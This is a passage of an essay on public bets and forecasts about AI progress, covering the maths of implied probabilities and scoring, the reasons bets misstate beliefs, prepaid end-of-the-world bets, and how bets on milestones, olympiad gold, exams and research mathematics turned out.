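| Outcome by the end of 2033 | Score of the 20% forecaster | Score of the 10% forecaster | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The growth happens | −1.61 | −2.30 | 0.69 in favour of 20% |
| It doesn't happen | −0.22 | −0.11 | 0.12 in favour of 10% |

The difference in scores is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two forecasters gave to the actual outcome. That ratio is 2 if the growth happens (20% against 10%) and 1.125 if it doesn't (90% against 80%). An observer who began with equal trust in both should be 67% confident that the 20% forecaster had the better model if the growth happens, but only 53% confident that the 10% forecaster did if it doesn't. So if 2033 ends without a boom, as both forecasters expect, the outcome will be only weak evidence about which of them had the better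 model.

An uneventful 2033 would separate other pairs of forecasts better. If the fast-growth bettor's probability were 50% and the other's 2%, it would favour the second forecast by almost two to one, though the stakes and the winner would be the same. The bet doesn't record these probabilities, so an observer who wants to know how much the outcome should count has to ask the bettors for them.

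### How many bets it takes

A long series of bets could separate even the 20% and 10% forecasters. If the first gives each of n independent events a 20% chance and the second gives each a 10% chance, the first expects 0.2n of them to happen and the second expects 0.1n. Assuming one forecaster is right about every probability, the actual count varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.16n) if that forecaster is the first and √(0.09n) if it is the second.

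To be right 95% of the time whichever forecaster is correct, an observer needs the two expected counts to be about 1.645 of each standard deviation apart:

0.1n = 1.645 × (0.4√n + 0.3√n).

This gives an n of about 133, or about 135 with exact counts. The observer would trust the first forecaster if 20 or more of the 135 events happened and the second if 19 or fewer did. An observer who can tolerate being wrong 10% of the time still needs about 80 events.

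Nobody has made close to 135 independent bets on AI progress. A bet on annual growth by 2033 takes more than seven years to resolve, and the outcomes of bets that resolve sooner tend to share causes. For example, one new training method could settle a bet on the mathematics olympiad and several bets on benchmark scores together.

Caplan has one of the longest public records, and he used it to make a similar point. After winning the first 20 of his bets to come due, he wrote on Econlib, an economics site, that a bet is like a tennis match, in which one victory only slightly raises the chance that the winner is the better player. But he thinks a run like his almost certainly shows superior judgement. If each bet had been a coin toss, the chance of 20 wins would be about one in a million. One of his readers asked, however, whether he picks bets he is very likely to win. Someone with a 95% chance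 of winning each bet would win 20 in a row 36% of the time, so we can learn little from a count of wins without knowing the odds. If his opponents gave him even odds on events that were 95% likely, he showed skill at finding people who were badly wrong, which is a different skill from telling a 20% chance from a 10% chance.

### Why people accept or refuse for other reasons

The formula for implied probability assumes that bettors care only about the expected number of dollars, and that a dollar is worth the same to them whenever and however they receive it. Real bettors depart from these assumptions in several ways, some large enough to reverse a decision.

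Time is the simplest factor. If the growth bet had required escrow in cash, Moll would have locked up $40,000 for about seven and a half years. Invested at 5% a year above inflation, that money would earn more than $17,000. The bet would have won him at most $10,000, so he should have refused it even if he were certain of winning. Leaving out escrow makes the bet possible, but he then has to trust the other side to pay.

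Risk aversion matters when the stake is a large part of someone's wealth. Suppose two people each think the chance of fast growth is 25%, and both value money by its logarithm, so that halving their savings would hurt as much as doubling them would help. The first has savings of $100,000 and the second has $1 million. For a bet on fast growth that stakes $25,000 to win $100,000, the first needs the chance to be above 29%, and the second needs it to be above 21%. Only the second accepts, although they hold the same belief.

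Money may also be worth less in the future that one side expects. If the economy grows by 15% in a year, the winners of the growth bet may already be much richer, and $40,000 will matter less to them. Let v be the value of a dollar in the fast-growth future, relative to a dollar in the ordinary one. The fast-growth side then breaks even when 4vp = 1 − p, or

p = 1/(1 + 4v).

If v is a half, the break-even probability is 33%. It is the same for the other side, which would lose money when money mattered less. If everyone valued dollars this way, the bet would separate people who put the probability above 33% from those who put it below, even though the stated odds imply 20%. For someone whose use for money becomes more urgent in a boom, v would be above 1 and the break-even probability would be below 20%. MacAskill may be such a person, because if he wins, Moll will pay $40,000 to a charity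 working on AI safety or similar risks.

This is a special case of an argument by the economics blogger Noah Smith. As quoted in *[LINK] Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, a post on LessWrong, Smith calls it a basic error to judge the risk of a bet without looking at everything else the bettor owns. For example, someone whose savings are mostly in AI companies might bet against an AI boom as insurance, accepting a likely loss in exchange for a payout if the shares collapse. Dourado, in *Some points on betting*, adds that much of what a person owns, in the broad sense, can't be traded on any market. A researcher's career may depend on AI succeeding, and outsiders can't adjust for that when they infer the researcher's beliefs from a bet.

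The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Bet On It's *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*, draws the stronger conclusion that portfolios reveal beliefs while bets reveal personality and "public posturing". Caplan replies that Cowen and Smith should then be able to infer a random person's beliefs from their investments. Caplan has a point, because most people hold an index fund or a house, which reveals almost nothing about their views on AI. A bet on a named event at stated odds is easier to interpret, provided the stake is small compared with the bettor's wealth and the event would not greatly change what money is worth. The stake in the growth bet is small enough for some people, but the event would greatly change what money is worth to nearly everyone.

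A bet also records only what someone believed on the day they made it. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (not the Marcus who criticised METR's chart) agreed that Remmelt would pay $5,000 if the market hadn't crashed by the end of 2026 and receive $25,000 if it had. These terms implied a 16.7% chance of a crash. Remmelt later lowered his own estimate to about one in eight, which gave him an expected loss of $1,250. The bet still stood, so anyone who saw only its terms would have thought he was more confident of a crash than he was.

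### Betting on the end of the world

Someone who expects AI to kill everyone can't collect on an ordinary bet if they're right, so in 2017 Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed that Caplan, the optimist, would pay first. Caplan (2017), in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, reports that he gave Yudkowsky $100 at once. Yudkowsky will repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that doesn't share human aims hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the bet's terms, the world hasn't ended if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. Yudkowsky's heirs take on the obligation if they inherit more than $200 of value from him.

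In 2026 a second person, Greg Colburn, accepted the same arrangement, with $250 up front against $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030 (Caplan, 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*).

Each pessimist receives half of what he might have to repay. If a dollar now is worth the same to him as a dollar in 2030, he breaks even when

250 = 500 × (1 − p),

where p is the chance that the world ends first. That gives 50%. But most people prefer money sooner, and could invest it. With a discount rate of r a year over t years, the condition becomes 250 × (1 + r)^t = 500 × (1 − p). At 5% a year, Colburn's break-even probability falls to about 40%. Yudkowsky's bet lasts 13 years, and his falls from 50% to about 6%.

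If we ignore the possibility that the world ends, a prepaid bet is a loan. When the borrower repays double after t years, the yearly interest rate is 2^(1/t) − 1. That is 5.5% above inflation for Yudkowsky. For Colburn, counting from April 2026, it is about 21%.

| Prepaid bet | Paid first | Repaid after inflation | Length | Yearly interest | Break-even chance of doom, no discounting | With a 5% discount rate |
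|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 years | 5.5% | 50% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 years | 21% | 50% | 40% |
| Caplan and Colburn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | about 3.7 years | 21% | 50% | 40% |

Caplan understood this in 2017, describing his side as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since otherwise he could have doubled his money without betting. He considered rates that high very unlikely but still far more likely than Yudkowsky's scenario. His estimate of the chance of doom hardly affects the decision to bet. If he would otherwise have saved the $100, betting it leaves him no worse off if the world ends.

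The middle row is a much larger bet. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024), Vasco Grilo explains that he gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development and that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo, or an organisation he chooses, €20,000 adjusted for inflation. Grilo signed the agreement with a "Gregory Hamish Colbourn". This is probably the same man as Caplan's Greg Colburn, because the names, the fears and the unusual form of the bet are nearly identical. Neither Caplan nor Grilo confirms this, and Caplan doesn't mention the earlier bet.

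Grilo puts the yearly risk of human extinction at about one in ten million, but that number played almost no part in his calculation. He assumed that his money would otherwise earn 5% a year in shares, or about 20% over the whole period, while the bet would double it. He therefore needed to receive at least 60% of the promised money on average (1.20 divided by 2). He mainly had to judge whether Colbourn would pay, and he expected to receive about 90% of the benefit.

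### What Colbourn was buying

Colbourn told Grilo that human-level AI was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. In the discussion below the post, he estimated a chance of about 50% that he would never have to repay, which is the break-even figure without discounting. He also expected his investments to more than double in the meantime if the world survived.

Several commenters argued that the bet was a mistake whatever Colbourn believed, because an ordinary loan would also go unrepaid if everyone died. Any loan costing less than 21% a year after inflation would therefore have been better. One commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, estimated that Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000 and repaid about €15,000. He also argued that betting on doom can't benefit someone who doesn't spend the money before the debt comes due. Caplan makes a related point in his 2026 post, saying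 he has never met anyone afraid of AI doom who claims to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last few years.

Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate could rise and he might lose the collateral. But he said his main reasons were that he thought money given to PauseAI in 2024 would do more than twice as much good as the same sum in 2028, and that he wanted a public bet to make other people take the danger seriously.

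So the bet was partly an advertisement. A critic in the same discussion objected that people who accept a financial loss for publicity, while presenting the bet as a test of beliefs, make all bets harder to interpret. The critic's example was the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who bet in 2023 that bitcoin would reach $1 million within 90 days and then conceded. Colbourn said he didn't expect a loss and was open about wanting attention, which makes his bet easier to interpret. But his side of the bet still doesn't show what probability he assigned to the outcome. He could have taken it if he believed the probability was 50%, or if he believed it was much lower but placed a high value on publicity.

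Requiring security would protect the lender but defeat the purpose of prepayment. If Colbourn had set aside €20,000 as security, he would have received €10,000 and lost the use of twice as much. One commenter told him that he would do better to give €10,000 of his own money to PauseAI. Colbourn disagreed, replying that he would get back any security beyond what he owed, and that he planned to hold about half his money for more than five years anyway because he saw roughly an even chance of surviving that long. Offering a house as security would avoid tying up cash, but someone who had consulted a lawyer told Colbourn that a court wouldn't enforce such a contract.

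Another commenter raised a more awkward problem. Someone who is nearly sure that the world will end soon has a strong reason to spend everything on preventing it and not to worry about repaying, so a more sincere pessimist is a worse credit risk. Colbourn rejected this reasoning and said he valued his reputation more than the sums involved.

### Betting as a discipline

The best-known slogan in favour of public bets is the title of economist Alex Tabarrok's 2012 Marginal Revolution post, *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit*. He was defending the election forecaster Nate Silver after the public editor of the New York Times complained about Silver's offer to bet one of his critics.

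The expected loss from betting on a public claim depends on how far the claim is from the bettor's private belief. Suppose a commentator says that explosive growth is likely but privately puts the chance at 5%. Taking MacAskill's side of the bet would cost them $7,500 on average, compared with $1,000 if they privately put the chance at 18%. The bet therefore discourages bluffing more than mild exaggeration, though a commentator whose audience is worth more than $7,500 to them may accept the loss.

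In Econlib's *Bets beat the market epistemically*, Caplan argues that bets force people to say clearly what they mean and raise the penalty for error. He writes that a single win doesn't prove anything but should tip an argument slightly towards the winner. He also thinks people who refuse to bet at all know deep down that they don't know what they are talking about. His "Bettor's Oath", which Metaculus reproduced when it opened a set of questions on his bets, commits the signer to bet on any statement that others challenge, or else refine it or take it back. A LessWrong page states a similar rule that anyone offered a bet they consider profitable should accept it or change their mind until they no longer consider it profitable. The rule allows exceptions, such as doubt about whether the other side will pay.

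The claim about refusals is the weakest part of this case. An article on Econlib compares it to schoolboys who dare a friend to pull a girl's hair and call him a coward when he won't. The friend may just be kind, and people have plenty of reasons other than fear for refusing to bet. In one well-known case, the economist Julian Simon had won a bet against the biologist Paul Ehrlich that natural resources would become cheaper. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a long list of new bets, and he turned them all down. According to Bet On It's *Truth Serum*, critics thought he had lost his nerve, but Simon said the proposed measures had little to do with human well-being, the subject of his predictions. A forecaster of AI progress could refuse a bet on a benchmark for the same reason, but an outsider who hasn't seen the offer can't tell whether that reason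 is sincere or an excuse.

A bet also contains no argument for the forecaster's belief. In a discussion on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson's blog, one reader accepted that another person's willingness to pay might be a reason to change one's mind, but denied that people who try to persuade each other this way are having a reasoned discussion. The reader also considered strong belief on a controversial subject weak evidence.

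The growth bet illustrates the objection. Someone who thinks AI will stay too weak to matter could take Moll's side, but so could someone who thinks AI will be very powerful while regulation or a shortage of electricity holds growth below 15%. Yudkowsky expects output to stay near its trend until the world ends, so he could also take Moll's side if he thought people would survive until the bet was settled. All three would win in 2034 or none would have a recorded result, so the bet wouldn't show whose reasoning was right. Observers need forecasters to write down their reasons, as Steinhardt did with his benchmark forecasts in 2022.

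A forecaster can be sincere and still be wrong. Tabarrok wrote in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) that he didn't think either side was bluffing and that he agreed with Moll. He took the large stakes as evidence that the disagreement was genuine, but he doesn't seem to have used them to judge who was right.

### What a market adds

If a prediction market contract pays $1 when an event happens and sells for 20 cents, its price implies a probability of about 20%, as 4:1 odds do. The platform usually holds the money, so traders don't need to trust each other. They can also sell their contracts if they change their minds, which Remmelt could not do with his bet unless Marcus agreed.

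In a prediction market, the size of a trade can give information about a trader's beliefs that a fixed bet doesn't. Someone who thinks an event is 90% likely can keep buying as the price rises from 20 cents, while someone who thinks it is 21% likely stops almost immediately. The final price combines the beliefs of many traders, weighted by how much money each is willing to risk, so it doesn't reveal what any one of them thinks. Traders also often use false names. A bet between two named people is therefore better for holding a particular forecaster to account, while a market is better for finding a single probability. The two can be combined, as when a reader opened a market on who would win the bet between Remmelt and Marcus after they published their terms.

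Prediction markets work badly for distant events, and many of the most important questions about AI are about such events. Suppose a platform pays no interest and offers a contract on the growth bet. A trader who is certain that the growth won't happen can buy the opposite contract and collect $1 in early 2034. But if stocks earn 5% a year after inflation, that dollar is worth only about 70 cents in August 2026, even if there is no inflation. The trader has no reason to pay more than that, so the growth contract could stay near 30 cents even if every trader thought the growth impossible.

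## Bets on AI progress and how they came out

Since 2022, the side that expected faster progress has won nearly every publicised bet on AI progress that has reached a result. A win counts as a success for straight-line extrapolation only if a trend line that existed when the bet was made pointed to the winner, and for most of the bets nobody had such a line. Several of the bets were also decided by the same event, the gold-medal scores of two AI systems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

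### Seven milestones

In April 2022, a LessWrong post put the chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years above 30%. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both studied trends in AI, responded with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They listed seven milestones and bet that AI would reach no more than one of them, offering even odds for a bet ending by 1 January 2026 and 3:1 odds in their favour for one ending by 1 January 2030. A user called Tomás B. took the 2026 bet, with $500 on each side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 bet, risking $1,500 against their $500.

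Commenters disagreed about what the offer showed. One pointed out that someone who believed the 30% figure had no obvious reason to accept the 3:1 bet, since Helm-Burger's side needed a 75% chance of winning to break even. Barnett answered that the milestones fell far short of human-level AI, so anyone who thought such AI was close should have found them much more likely. Others concluded that Barnett must expect rapid progress himself. He did put his chance of losing the 2030 bet above 50%, but he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. He also expected a wide gap between high benchmark scores and a transformed economy.

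A list of seven gave the other side many ways to win. If the milestones were independent and equally likely, Barnett and Besiroglu would have broken even on the 2026 bet when each milestone had a 23% chance, because

0.77⁷ + 7 × 0.23 × 0.77⁶ ≈ 0.50.

The same calculation for 2030 gives 34%. Real milestones share causes, so they tend to arrive together or not at all. This would have helped Barnett and Besiroglu somewhat.

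| Milestone | Trend in April 2022 | Position on 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of the MMLU exam | Average score rising steadily | Average passed 80% in 2023; every subject doubtful |
| A training run of 10³⁰ operations, or on hardware worth $1 billion at cloud prices | Compute doubling every six months | Unclear |
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | None (best score still 6.9%) | Met in September 2024 |
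| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming benchmark | No long record | No clear public result |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad | None | Met in July 2025 |
| A robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes | None | No known demonstration that meets the rules |
| Tesla's self-driving system makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | No suitable published record | No suitable published record |

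AI had therefore reached at least two of the milestones by the deadline, enough for Barnett and Besiroglu to lose. The MMLU milestone is doubtful because it required more than 80% in each of 57 subjects, and the answer keys for some of them, notably virology, contain many errors. The compute milestone is unclear because companies had largely stopped publishing how much compute they used. The Tesla milestone required a document from Tesla, so the company could have met the standard without anyone being able to prove it.

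### What Barnett had not checked

Barnett later reviewed the list and was shocked by how poor his reasoning had been on almost every item. Training compute had been doubling every six months, and he found that he would easily lose that item if the trend lasted another three and a half years. Compute would double seven times in that period, growing 128-fold. If cloud prices fell by 30% a year, a rate the bet's rules used to adjust the cost of older runs, the cost of a training run would rise about 37-fold, enough to go from $27 million to $1 billion.

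MMLU also had a usable trend. A straight line extended from the scores of GPT-2 to UnifiedQA came close to predicting the best score for June 2022, and it reached an average of 80% in late 2023, two years before the deadline. Barnett had also misremembered the score for random guessing as 20%, when it is 25%.

MATH had no useful trend to extrapolate, but reading its problems would have helped forecasters. Barnett had relied on others' descriptions of them as difficult competition problems. He downloaded the data only after Google's Minerva scored 50.3% in mid-2022, and estimated that about 80% of the problems needed no sophisticated mathematical insight. He also learned that the old record of 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, and that the benchmark's creators had not given any larger model the same training. The record had stayed flat partly because few people had tried to beat it, so extending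 the flat line would have underestimated what models could do.

After Minerva's release, Barnett put his chance of winning at 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. These are the break-even probabilities, so by his own estimate his expected profit on each bet had fallen to zero within three months. He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded on 23 December. Both paid, although one of the winners reserved the right to return the money if the world turned out unexpectedly well.

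The bet was closer than the early concessions suggest. When Barnett conceded, AI had probably met none of the seven milestones under the bet's rules. He didn't think he had lost yet, but he expected that any win would be on a technicality. AI reached the second clear milestone, olympiad gold, only five months before the 2026 deadline.

Barnett wrote in a comment on Manifold's prediction market about the bet, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, that past trends had implied he and Tamay would lose unless progress slowed a lot. The trends in compute and MMLU did imply this, since reaching two milestones was enough for them to lose. But it is unclear whether AI reached those two under the bet's rules, and there was no trend to extend for the two it plainly reached, MATH and olympiad gold. Someone extrapolating from trends would have picked the right side of the bet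 but could not have predicted the events that would have settled it.

### Olympiad gold

Barnett and Besiroglu took their olympiad criteria from Christiano, who had already made forecasts with Yudkowsky on the same question. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI system built before the contest would win gold, under the usual time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave 16%. They bet no money and agreed to keep score in bits, using the logarithmic score. Gold would earn Yudkowsky log₂(16/8) = 1 bit. If no system won gold, Christiano would earn log₂(92/84) ≈ 0.13 bits.

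One bit means that an observer who had trusted both men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano first proposed that rule and then withdrew it as a recommendation, because neither of them had thought very carefully about the question. He also warned in advance that people would learn little about trend extrapolation from the result, since there was almost no trend to extrapolate. Few people had invested in AI that proves theorems, so even a sudden success would not show that progress is jumpy in fields where many people compete.

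Some commenters were more optimistic than either of them. One put the chance at 30%. Another, who had won a silver medal at the olympiad in 2016, argued that the problems vary so much from year to year that a program could win gold in a favourable year without being able to solve the hardest ones.

In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. According to a commenter, Christiano confirmed the outcome, which gave Yudkowsky his bit of credit. Christiano had separately given AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, and neither company's system solved it. Yudkowsky had not given a probability for that question, so nobody earned credit for it.

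Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little about new abilities. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. An olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but in 2025 the five that the systems solved were rated from 5 to 25 and the sixth was rated 50, a level only two other problems had reached since 2000. Google had announced in May that one of its systems had solved a problem rated 30 from the US olympiad. AlphaProof, an earlier and more specialised Google system, had solved one rated 40 from the 2024 international contest. A system only slightly better than existing ones would therefore have got the same score in 2025 as a much better one.

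Epoch AI did see an advance in reliability. The systems could submit only one answer to each problem, and their five proofs contained no logical gaps. This advance matters beyond mathematics because the proofs were written in ordinary language, so a computer could not check them automatically.

Christiano's 8% forecast already allowed for an easy set of problems. In the discussion below his post, he wrote that one of the four contests would probably be quite easy, and that this possibility accounted for most of his estimate. So although an easy set may explain why gold came in 2025 instead of a year later, it doesn't excuse his forecast.

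He had also said that a gold medal might raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to 40%, though by less if the system could not solve the hardest problems. By that reasoning, the 2025 result should have raised it by the smaller amount.

The same medals decided a $500 bet from 2023. A LessWrong user bet Michael Vassar that AI would win olympiad gold by 2026. When they made the bet, forecasters could see fast progress on easier mathematics tests such as MATH, but there was not yet a series of AI scores on the olympiad. In July 2024, after Google's system reached the silver-medal standard, the user wrote that winning the bet now looked very likely.

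### An exam that went from D to A in three months

Barnett did better in his next bet, against Bryan Caplan. In early January 2023, Caplan gave ChatGPT his labour economics midterm. It scored 31 out of 100, a D, and he concluded that enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria. *AI Bet!* sets out the terms of his bet with Barnett, for $500 each. Barnett wins if, by 30 January 2029, an AI of his choice gets an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms. Caplan grades the answers, but Barnett can appeal to Alex Tabarrok over a flawed exam or unfair marking. Barnett paid his $500 in advance.

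Caplan had won all 24 of his earlier bets that had come due. He reasoned from a base rate (the share of similar cases in which something happened), writing that at least 95% of new technologies are heavily oversold and deliver too little. One reader objected that this rule would be right 95% of the time but wrong about every technology that does change the world.

The base rate was also for a different outcome from the one in the bet, since a technology can disappoint investors and still get much better at economics exams. Barnett looked at the direction of progress instead. Ten years earlier, software could rarely give a coherent answer to an exam question, so he saw a D as a sign of rapid improvement. He had only one score on Caplan's exam and could not extrapolate from it, but scores on related tests such as MMLU were rising fast.

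GPT-4 came out in March. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan graded its answers to the same exam at 73, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. He had expected a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett ran the exam separately and gave the model 66, also an A, since As start at 60. GPT-4 answered "false" to a question on credit markets in one run and "true" in the other, so its score depended partly on luck.

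Caplan first suspected that the exam had leaked into GPT-4's training data, so he gave GPT-4 an exam from a new course, for which no earlier exams existed. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan (2023) reports that GPT-4 got the highest score in the class, which convinced him that its ability was real.

The requirement for five As out of six explains how Caplan could expect such a large improvement and still like the bet. If an AI has probability p of an A on each exam, and the exams are independent, Barnett's chance of winning is

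6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶.

If p is 0.5, as Caplan originally expected for 2029, this probability is only 11%. After seeing GPT-4's answers, Caplan put his own chance of winning at 10–15%, which corresponds to a p of about 0.9.

Caplan refused to concede because he could still win by luck and because inflation kept reducing the real value of what he would have to repay. The bet formally stays open until its deadline in January 2029. In February 2025, Manifold's traders gave him a 7% chance of winning.

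### A mathematician who conceded early

By March 2025, Besiroglu was betting on fast progress against Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who had criticised exaggerated claims about AI. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) sets out the terms. By March 2030, an AI has to write number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. It must do so without detailed guidance and at a computing cost of at most $100,000 per paper. Besiroglu risked $250 to win $750, so he needed a 25% chance of winning to break even. Litt was to judge the result.

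In February 2026, Litt wrote that he expected to lose the bet, in a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He conceded in early August, more than three years ahead of the deadline, although he had money and his reputation at stake. The concession came after OpenAI announced that its Astra model had produced new results on ten long-standing problems. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, an interview published that month, quotes him as saying that the event in the bet "still has not happened" but that he expected it very soon.

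Litt explained that he had misjudged both the speed of progress and the form it would take. In 2025 the models had far more knowledge than any mathematician but still produced little good research, so he thought they lacked some essential abilities. Some of those abilities proved easier to acquire than he expected, and others proved unnecessary. He had also assumed that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. But by his account, the high-quality work the models produced in 2026 covered only a small part of what mathematicians do.

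There was no trend line for research mathematics in March 2025, but METR published its task-length study later that month. From a one-hour horizon in February 2025, the study's 207-day doubling time gives about 470 hours by March 2030, or nearly three months of full-time work. The faster 143-day doubling time gives about 7,400 hours, or more than three and a half years. A strong paper often takes months or years, so the slower rate left the bet uncertain and the faster one favoured Besiroglu. Both rates came mainly from software tasks, so a forecaster would have had to assume that mathematics was improving at a similar rate.

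### When optimists were too early

Scott Alexander won a bet on AI images, but only after claiming victory too early. In June 2022 he bet that by June 2025 an AI would be able to draw scenes in which every object had the right features and position. The AI had to get at least three of five complicated prompts right. Alexander (2025) recounts in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that he declared victory in September 2022 with images from Google's Imagen, but an independent evaluator decided that they fell short. Newer systems also failed in January 2024, and ChatGPT's 4o model finally passed in 2025.

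No benchmark tracked this ability when Alexander made the bet, so he relied on a general impression that image models were improving quickly. He was right about the three-year deadline but would have lost with a deadline of January 2024. His first claim to have won shows that a bettor who expects fast progress can be too generous when judging it.

In an older bet, the side that expected faster progress lost. In 1968, David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet the computer scientist John McCarthy £500 that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. Other AI researchers joined McCarthy, bringing the total to £1,250. Levy won the deciding match 3½ to 1½ in 1978 against Chess 4.7, one of the best programs of its time. In 1968, computers had only recently begun to compete in human tournaments, so McCarthy's side had little data for a trend line. The program Deep Thought beat Levy in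 1989, eleven years after the bet's deadline.

### Bets that are still open

The largest open bets concern the economy, where the existing trend favours the sceptics. Holden Karnofsky wins $5,000 from Caplan if, in any year up to 2044, inflation-adjusted world output is at least four times or at most half its 2024 level. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky needs about a 17% chance of winning to break even. Quadrupling output in 20 years requires growth of 7.2% a year, and at 3% a year output would not double. As Caplan notes, Karnofsky himself believes his side of the bet would have lost in every earlier 20-year period.

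In the growth bet between Moll and MacAskill's side, the long-run trend of about 2% a year also favours Moll. A forecaster who extrapolates straight lines has to choose between the steady trend in economic output and the steep trend in AI capability. These bets will partly test which trend was the better predictor.

Caplan's two end-of-the-world bets run until 2030. He grants that AI has developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected, but he still dismisses the danger of extinction. Remmelt's bet on an AI market crash runs until the end of 2026. It is more about whether investors have paid too much for AI than about whether AI improves.

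Two other open bets test AI's abilities more directly. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $10,000 that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. To pass, it must convince judges in long conversations that it is human. Kurzweil relied heavily on exponential trends in computer hardware, but he had no comparable trend for conversational ability. In February 2025, Manifold's traders gave a computer a 63% chance of passing by the deadline. Gary Marcus, who criticised the reaction to METR's chart, has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether AI will master at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-level discovery.

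Sceptics have kept offering bets. In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer challenged Scott Alexander to one in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, where he complains that betting is now the only way to get anyone to take scepticism seriously. DeBoer wins only if the economy avoids a list of dramatic changes for three years. For example, no occupational category in the official US statistics can lose half its jobs.

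In *AI and the Economy*, Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning and warned that a tiny category could lose half its jobs without any upheaval in the wider economy. As with Barnett and Besiroglu's list, each extra condition gives the sceptic another way to lose. If ten independent conditions each have a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold is only about 60%.

### What the results can show

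| Bet | Dates | Stakes or forecasts | Trend line when they made the bet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy v McCarthy and others, chess | 1968 to 1978 | £1,250 in total | Very little data | Sceptic won |
| Kurzweil v Kapor, Turing test | 2002 to 2029 | $10,000 each | Hardware only, favoured Kurzweil | Open |
| Christiano v Yudkowsky, olympiad gold | 2022 to 2025 | 8% v 16%, no money | Almost none | Gold in July 2025, one bit to Yudkowsky |
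| Barnett and Besiroglu v Tomás B., seven milestones | 2022 to 2026 | $500 each | For two milestones, favoured Tomás B. | Sceptics conceded in 2023; at least two milestones met by the deadline |
| Barnett and Besiroglu v Helm-Burger, same milestones | 2022 to 2030 | $500 v $1,500 | For two milestones, favoured Helm-Burger | Sceptics conceded in 2023 |
| Alexander, accurate images | 2022 to 2025 | Three of five prompts | None measured | Alexander won |
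| Caplan v Barnett, economics exams | 2023 to 2029 | $500 each | One score, but related tests favoured Barnett | Open; Caplan expects to lose |
| LessWrong user v Vassar, olympiad gold | 2023 to 2026 | $500 | Related tests only, favoured the user | Gold in July 2025 |
| Litt v Besiroglu, research mathematics | 2025 to 2030 | $750 v $250 | None for research mathematics | Litt conceded in 2026, before the event |
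| Remmelt v Marcus, AI market crash | To the end of 2026 | $5,000 v $25,000 | Not about AI's abilities | Open |
| Caplan v Karnofsky, world output | To 2044 | $5,000 v $1,000 | World output, favours Caplan | Open |
| Moll and Ho v MacAskill and others, US growth | 2026 to 2033 | $240,000 v $60,000 | US output, favours Moll and Ho | Open |

Counting wins in the table would exaggerate the optimists' success, because most of the bets are on whether something will happen before a deadline. The optimist can win as soon as it happens, but the sceptic usually has to wait until the deadline. Suppose people make 100 ten-year bets, the event happens in half of them, and its timing is spread evenly over the decade. After five years, optimists will have won 25 and sceptics none, even though each side will eventually win 50. Early concessions by sceptics make the imbalance larger.

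A fairer count includes only the four recent bets whose deadlines have passed: the seven milestones by 2026, the Christiano–Yudkowsky forecast, Alexander's images and the bet with Vassar. The optimists were right in all four, but three depended on the same olympiad medals. Even the milestones bet would have had only one clear success, on MATH, if no system had won gold by 2026. The four results are therefore closer to two independent observations.

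The number of independent wins affects how far the record should change anyone's mind. Four would favour the hypothesis that optimists win 80% of such bets, rather than 50%, by 0.8⁴/0.5⁴, or about 6.6 to 1. Two would favour it by only about 2.6 to 1.

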